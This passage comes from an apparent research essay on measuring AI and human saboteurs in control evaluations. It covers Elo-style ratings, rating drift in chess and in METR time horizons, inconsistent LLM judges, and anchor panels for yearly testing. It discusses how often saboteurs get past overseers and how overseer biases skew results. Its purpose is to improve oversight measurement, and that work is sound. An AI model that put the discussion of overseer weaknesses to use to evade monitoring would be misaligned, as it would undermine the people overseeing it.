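Within poker, too, the overall ranking did not predict every matchup. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third on chips won, because it won a great deal from those three. It would have placed lower if the ranking had counted matches. If some successful sabotage does much more harm than the rest, a control evaluation faces the same choice between counting successes and weighting them by harm.

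None of these pools included people, so they provide no direct evidence on whether humans and models can be ranked in a single order. They do cast doubt on using a single rating for all kinds of covert work, even for models alone. But chess and poker differ more than two office tasks are likely to, and the order within each kind of task may be fairly stable.

### Judges with inconsistent preferences

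The overseer can also cause non-transitivity, particularly if it is an AI model comparing pieces of work. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had AI judges choose the better of two models' answers to the same instruction, then looked for cases where the verdicts on three models contradicted each other. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4 percent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5 percent when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21 to 23 percent, close to the 25 percent expected if each verdict were a coin flip.

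One cause of the contradictions was position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17 to 44 percent, compared with choosing the order at random. Some contradictions remained even where the order made no difference.

Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles among 20 models once they averaged over all the instructions. But the gaps between models were slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have scored 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. It scored 72 percent, a discrepancy of about 33 Elo points.

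Small discrepancies were enough to change the rankings. Evaluations usually compare every model with one fixed baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the results gave a ranking closer to human preferences. Testing saboteurs against a single overseer is like using a fixed baseline, and the equivalent remedy is to use several overseers.

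Both judges are now old, and the stronger one was much more consistent, so current models may do better. Many overseers score one transcript at a time instead of comparing two. This rules out this kind of contradiction, but the scores could still be biased toward one saboteur's style.

### How large a cyclic part would mislead

Let $s_M$ and $s_H$ be the ratings of a model and a person, and let $x_{M,o}$ and $x_{H,o}$ be what the ratings leave unexplained about each one's results against overseer *o*. Then

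$$\text{model's lead against } o = (s_M - s_H) + (x_{M,o} - x_{H,o}).$$

The second bracket is the cyclic part of the comparison. It reverses the order if it has the opposite sign to the rating gap and is larger in magnitude. In the earlier invented example, where one saboteur leads by 141 points, the higher-rated saboteur is the less capable one against any overseer for which the cyclic part is below −141.

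Predictions become inaccurate well before that point. The table continues the same example, in which the person succeeds in 10 percent of runs and the ratings predict that the model will succeed in 20 percent.

| Cyclic part | Model's actual lead | Model's actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| −200 points | −59 | 7% |
| −100 | 41 | 12% |
| −50 | 91 | 16% |
| 0 | 141 | 20% |
| +50 | 191 | 25% |
| +100 | 241 | 31% |
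| +200 | 341 | 44% |

The positive values are the dangerous ones for a safety decision. They don't change the order, so a laboratory that checked only whether the model still ranked above the person would miss them.

The studies in this section cover most of this range and go beyond it. A discrepancy like the 33 points among Xu and colleagues' judges would hardly matter. In the AlphaGo circle, Elo ratings put the policy version 63 points ahead of the value version when it was really 147 points behind. That 210-point error would be enough to reverse a 141-point lead. The opponent trained against KataGo would overturn almost any rating gap.

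A cyclic part is a difference between two gaps, so detecting it takes more runs than measuring an average gap. If both saboteurs succeed about half the time against each of two overseers, it takes about 190 runs per pairing of saboteur and overseer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 141-point difference. At two hours a run, the human saboteur's runs alone would take 760 hours, so it would make sense to choose two overseers that work in very different ways.

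## Whether the scale keeps its meaning as people and models change

A laboratory that tests saboteurs every year needs a rating of 400 to mean the same thing from year to year. Its meaning may change because the people, models and overseers all change, even if each year's results fit a single order. This change in meaning is called drift.

### Four changes that look like inflation

Suppose the average rating of a laboratory's AI saboteurs rises from 300 to 400 in a year. The laboratory may have stopped testing weak models, which raises the average without changing any model's rating. It may have given new models starting ratings that were too high. The gaps between ratings may have widened, putting the top models further ahead without any gain in ability. Or the models may have become better saboteurs. People call all four inflation, but only the last makes the models more dangerous.

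In chess, a change in who is rated can look like a change in skill. Howard (2026) shows in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* that the average rating on the list of FIDE, the international chess federation, fell steeply after 1993. It fell because FIDE lowered the minimum rating in steps from 2205 to 1000, which let weaker players join the list, and not because players got worse. The average among players rated at least 2205 has been roughly constant since the early 1980s, but this doesn't rule out drift, because anyone who falls below 2205 drops out of that average.

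Top chess ratings have risen since the 1970s. Some lists from that decade have nobody above 2700, while the July 2026 list has 35 such players. Howard cites research that compared players' moves with a computer's choices and found that a 2700 player today is about as strong as one in 1971. This suggests that the best players have improved and that their higher ratings reflect that improvement.

### How a running update passes points around

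Chess federations adjust ratings after each event by *K* times the difference between actual and expected score. If both players have the same *K*, one gains what the other loses, so the total points in the pool stay the same.

This causes trouble when a player joins with the wrong rating. Suppose nine players are correctly rated 1600, and a tenth who is just as good joins at 1200. The formula predicts that the newcomer will score 9 percent against the others, but the actual score is 50 percent. With a *K* of 20, each game at first moves about 8 points from an established player to the newcomer. If the ten keep playing one another, they all end up near 1560. The original nine have then lost about 40 points each without playing any worse, and they will take points from correctly rated players elsewhere.

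*The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018) points out that the average rating of active players also drifts if those who retire differ systematically from the average. A player who joins at 1200 and retires at 2000 takes 800 points out of the pool.

Organizers have tried several ways to adjust ratings as players improve. FIDE gives new players and most juniors a *K* of 40 and most adults 20, so a junior can gain 16 points from a game in which an adult loses only 8. But when two improving juniors play each other, one gains only what the other loses. Scotland's chess federation therefore adds points to a junior's rating when it calculates the opponent's expected score, so both juniors gain from a draw. *An Elo-based rating system for TopCoder SRM* (2019), which covers a series of programming contests, raises the starting rating by a fixed amount each year because newcomers practice on past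 rounds and arrive better prepared.

Small errors in these repairs can add up. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) found that when promoted clubs brought slightly more or fewer points into a league than relegated clubs took out, the league's ratings drifted noticeably over 25 seasons. Matches within the league couldn't reveal the drift because every club's rating moved together, and clubs in most leagues play few international matches.

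### Fitting all the results at once

A laboratory can avoid the newcomer problem by fitting all its results together, as engine testers do. A joint fit has no starting ratings to get wrong, so it would give the ten equal players equal ratings, and nobody would lose points to the newcomer. In the forum thread that De Billoëz started, Kominek argued that inflation in the usual sense applies only to rating lists that are updated as results come in.

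The overall level of the ratings still depends on a convention. If the ratings must average zero, adding a model 500 points better than the average of four others lowers each of those four ratings by 100 points. The laboratory can prevent this by fixing one participant's rating, as long as that participant never changes.

The spacing between ratings also depends on the pool. Kominek found that including versions of Stockfish up to 11 spreads out his whole list, while including versions 12 and above compresses it. The combined list is a compromise between the two.

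A joint fit also assumes that each participant's strength stays constant, which is true of a stored model with fixed settings but not of a person who is learning. Suppose an overseer becomes 100 points stricter halfway through a series of runs, but the laboratory treats it as the same overseer. The fit gives it a single difficulty about halfway between the two levels. Saboteurs who faced only the early version are then rated about 50 points too high, and those who faced only the later version about 50 points too low. If older models faced the early version and newer models the later one, the fit would underrate the newer models by about 100 points relative to the older ones.

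### How FIDE's ratings stretched

The gaps between FIDE ratings have drifted, as well as their overall level. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) compared five years of games with the official predictions. Players who led by 200 points should have scored 76 percent but scored 68 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 131 points. With a *K* of 20, such a player could expect to lose about 16 points over ten of these games while playing normally.

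Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60 percent as large as differences in rating. Against opponents rated 1400, players rated 1000 performed at 1144 and players rated 2000 performed at 1731, so a 1,000-point gap in rating corresponded to a 587-point gap in performance. Players rated 1500 to 1700 did worse than expected against weaker opponents but better than expected against stronger ones. This is what we would expect if ratings across the whole list were spread too far apart, not if the stronger players were simply overrated.

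Improving juniors and declining older players could produce a similar pattern. Sonas (2023), in an earlier report also titled *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, therefore separated out players aged 20 to 38, whose actual and expected scores had both averaged 55.2 percent from 2015 to 2021. He maintains that the ratings of all players, not just the young and the old, are too spread out.

Sonas blames the formula that sets players' first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, people who started with low ratings were usually underrated and soon gained points, while people who started with high ratings were usually overrated and soon lost them. The two effects roughly canceled out. In later years far more people started low, most often between 1000 and 1199, and their opponents lost points as the newcomers' ratings rose. Those opponents became slightly underrated and took points from others in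 turn. The losses spread slowly upward from the bottom because the best players mostly play one another, so low ratings fell more than high ones. Every January from 2010 on, FIDE had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or higher, even as huge numbers of juniors joined below them.

The quality of chess players' moves gives an independent check on whether ratings keep their meaning. ChessBase's *The Elo ratings* found that players with a given rating made errors of about the same average size from 1993 to 2004. After FIDE lowered the minimum rating to 1600, the errors became smaller, so the same rating indicated a stronger player.

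### The correction and its results

On March 1, 2024, FIDE gave players rated between 1000 and 2000 a one-time bonus:

$$\text{bonus} = 0.40 \times (2000 - \text{rating}).$$

A player at 1000 rose to 1400, one at 1500 rose to 1700, and one at 2000 stayed at 2000. The new rating is a linear function of the old one (0.6 times the old rating plus 800). *Should these quantities be linear* (2023) had estimated a similar shift of close to 400 points at the bottom of the scale, by taking the straight-line trend in move quality among players above 2000 and extending it to lower ratings.

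FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400. To keep the stretch from returning, it now adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to every newcomer's results. By Elo's formula, a newcomer who scores one point in five games against players rated 1500 has a performance rating of 1259. Adding the two draws makes that two points in seven games against an average rating of 1586, which gives a performance rating of 1427.

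Sonas expected these changes to fix about two-thirds of the problem. He estimated that the pool was about 110 million points short, and the bonus added about 70 million.

Assessments since then suggest that drift has continued, though the evidence is mixed. vladchess found in *FIDE Ratings Revisited* that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025. But about 3,500 people were joining the list of roughly 500,000 each month. If their ratings were 150 points below the average, they would lower it by about one point a month even if every rating were correct.

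*Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, by Ghita, provides stronger evidence from nearly 200,000 games between players from different countries in 2025. Vietnamese players performed an estimated 101 points above their ratings and Austrian players 64 points below. A Vietnamese and an Austrian player with the same rating could therefore differ by 165 points in strength. More than 80 percent of FIDE-rated chess that year was between players from the same country, which leaves few games to correct such gaps. Ghita credits the reform with partly correcting newcomers' ratings. Both articles appear to be by the same blogger, who sells a book on the subject, and neither is an official evaluation.

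Ratings for human and AI saboteurs could drift apart in the same way, though this is an inference. If only a few overseers face saboteurs from both pools, the ratings may predict results well within each pool while the estimated offset between the pools becomes inaccurate.

FIDE has also changed the rules since the reform. It had counted any rating lead above 400 points as exactly 400, which capped the expected score at 92 percent. From October 1, 2025, the cap no longer applies to players rated 2650 or above, according to FIDE (2025). FIDE wanted to stop elite players from gaining rating points against amateurs.

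*Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) gives Sonas's calculation of how the change affects a grandmaster who scores 12.5 points in 13 games against players rated far lower. A grandmaster rated just below 2650 gains 5 rating points, while one rated just above it loses 5 for the same results. Neither version of the rule predicts results well. Players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 96.5 percent in 199 games against opponents below 2000, where the old rule gave an expected score of 92 percent and the new one gives close to 100. *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points* (TarjeiJS) reports that FIDE's chief executive acknowledged that it had run no simulations before the change. A laboratory that changes its scoring rules partway through a series of control evaluations would create the same kind of break in its scale.

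### Drift in measures of AI

Measures of AI drift partly because models outgrow the tasks and testers have to replace them. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks behind the time horizons from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to different software. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. These are the seven it listed with horizons under both versions, at a 50 percent success rate:

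| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell while those for newer models rose, which made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two figures were based on slightly different sets of models.

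Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, used seven shared models to fit

$$\log_2(\text{new horizon}) = \alpha + \beta \log_2(\text{old horizon}).$$

Costa found a slope, β, of 1.206, with a 95 percent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If β were 1, every horizon would have changed by the same factor, and a single correction would fix them all. Instead, the new version shifted the horizons and also increased the ratios between them, so two models whose horizons differed tenfold under the old version would differ about sixteenfold under the new one.

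However, this finding depends heavily on two old models, both versions of GPT-4. A line fitted to the seven pairs in the table has a slope of about 1.26, well inside Costa's interval. Without the two GPT-4 versions, the slope is about 1.03, and the other five models just look about 23 percent better than before. Costa still got slopes of at least 1.126 when leaving out one model at a time, but that check never removes both versions of GPT-4, which may well share the same quirks.

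Seven models are too few to detect small changes in slope reliably. Costa calculates that they give an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if it is about 25 percent or larger. Detecting a 10 percent change as reliably would take about 31 shared models, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Fewer might be enough if testers chose them to cover the whole range of scores.

The choice of scale can also create an apparent stretch. Costa compared six models' results on the exam benchmark MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.312 in raw percentages. In log-odds, the unit behind Elo ratings, it was 0.976, with an interval from 0.793 to 1.159, which includes 1, so there was no clear stretch.

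Estimates can change even when the tasks and runs stay the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the original analysis mistakenly included a penalty term that made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing the term lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models' horizons less. Comparing a horizon published before the fix with one published after it would therefore mix the effect of the correction with any real difference in ability.

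The mix of prompts on a public leaderboard can also change over time. Costa notes that this happens on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. If visitors start asking more programming questions, models that are good at programming should gain points without having improved. Costa doesn't estimate the size of this drift. The audit also cites a finding that the same stored answers can get different scores when testers replace the AI judge, which is a direct concern for anyone using an AI model as the overseer.

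### Saboteurs a year later

None of these measures rates human and AI saboteurs together, so applying them to control evaluations is an inference. But a yearly evaluation would have most of the same problems at once, because developers retire models, overseers improve, people learn from earlier rounds, and the laboratory may hire different people.

In the earlier invented example, people got past an overseer in 40 percent of runs and a model in 60 percent, an offset of 141 points. A year later, the laboratory tests a new model and newly hired people against an upgraded overseer. The people succeed in 23 percent of runs and the new model in 60 percent, which doubles the offset to 282 points. Whether models have pulled further ahead of people depends on how last year's participants do against the upgraded overseer.

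| Success against the upgraded overseer | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New people | 23% | 23% |
| New model | 60% | 60% |
| Last year's model | 40% | 40% |
| Last year's people | 23% | 40% |
| New model's lead over last year's people | 282 points | 141 points |

In both cases, last year's model has dropped from 60 to 40 percent, so the overseer is 141 points stricter with it, and the new model is 141 points better than the old one. In case 1, last year's people have dropped by the same amount, so the overseer is stricter with everyone by that amount, and the model's lead over people has really doubled.

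In case 2, last year's people do as well as before. One possible explanation is that the upgrade made the overseer stricter only with models, and the new people are 141 points less capable than the old ones. The new model would then lead last year's people by no more than the old model did. Another is that last year's people learned enough to make up for a stricter overseer. The laboratory can test this second explanation by running them against the original overseer again. If they now succeed in about 60 percent of runs, up from 40 percent, practice explains the result.

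### What a panel of anchors can correct

The repeat runs in this example use anchors over time instead of between groups. A laboratory could choose a fixed panel of anchors at the start and test it every year. Costa recommends something similar for AI benchmarks, including a panel of models with public weights, so that nobody can withdraw them.

| Anchor | What it can correct | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
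| Stored AI saboteurs | Overseers that become stricter with models | They stop succeeding against newer overseers |
| Stored overseers | Change in the saboteurs, including learning by people | Newer saboteurs almost always get past them |
| Stored transcripts | Change in how often overseers notice the same behavior | The behavior becomes dated, or overseers train on it |
| Returning people | Change in who the laboratory hires | They learn, lose interest or leave |

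Stored models are the cheapest anchors to run, but storing only the weights isn't enough to keep their scores comparable. When METR changed its testing software, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks, probably because the old setup gave them slightly better prompts and tools. METR left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to work with the new tools. A laboratory should therefore store the prompts, tools and settings along with the model.

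Anchors are useful only while they produce both successes and failures, so the panel also needs some that are too strong or too strict to be useful at first.

Reusing transcripts saves the most human time. If people have completed 100 runs at two hours each, a laboratory can show the records to a new overseer without paying for another 200 hours. But those people were facing the old overseer. With a stricter one, they might have been more careful, or the overseer might have stopped them halfway. Old transcripts therefore test only whether an overseer notices a fixed piece of behavior, which is one half of covert capability. They also stop being a fair test if the new overseer's developers have used them for training.

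Retesting the same people is the most direct way to check the human side of the scale, but they are also the hardest reference to keep unchanged. In Howard's data, future grandmasters improved rapidly at first and then plateaued. If saboteurs learn the same way, their first few runs would be the least stable reference, so a laboratory could give them practice before it starts counting their results. It should also record who fails to return, because if the least successful people drop out, the group will appear to have improved even if nobody in it has.

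A small panel is enough to correct a shift in the scale but not a modest stretch. If Costa's figure of 31 carries over to saboteurs, a laboratory could store 31 models fairly easily, but bringing back 31 people for 50 runs each would take 3,100 hours every year.

Every anchor eventually needs replacing. When SSDF, the Swedish association that rates chess engines, upgraded its test computers, it kept its rating list continuous by playing games between the old machines and the new ones. A laboratory could likewise replace a few anchors each year and run the old ones alongside their replacements before retiring them.
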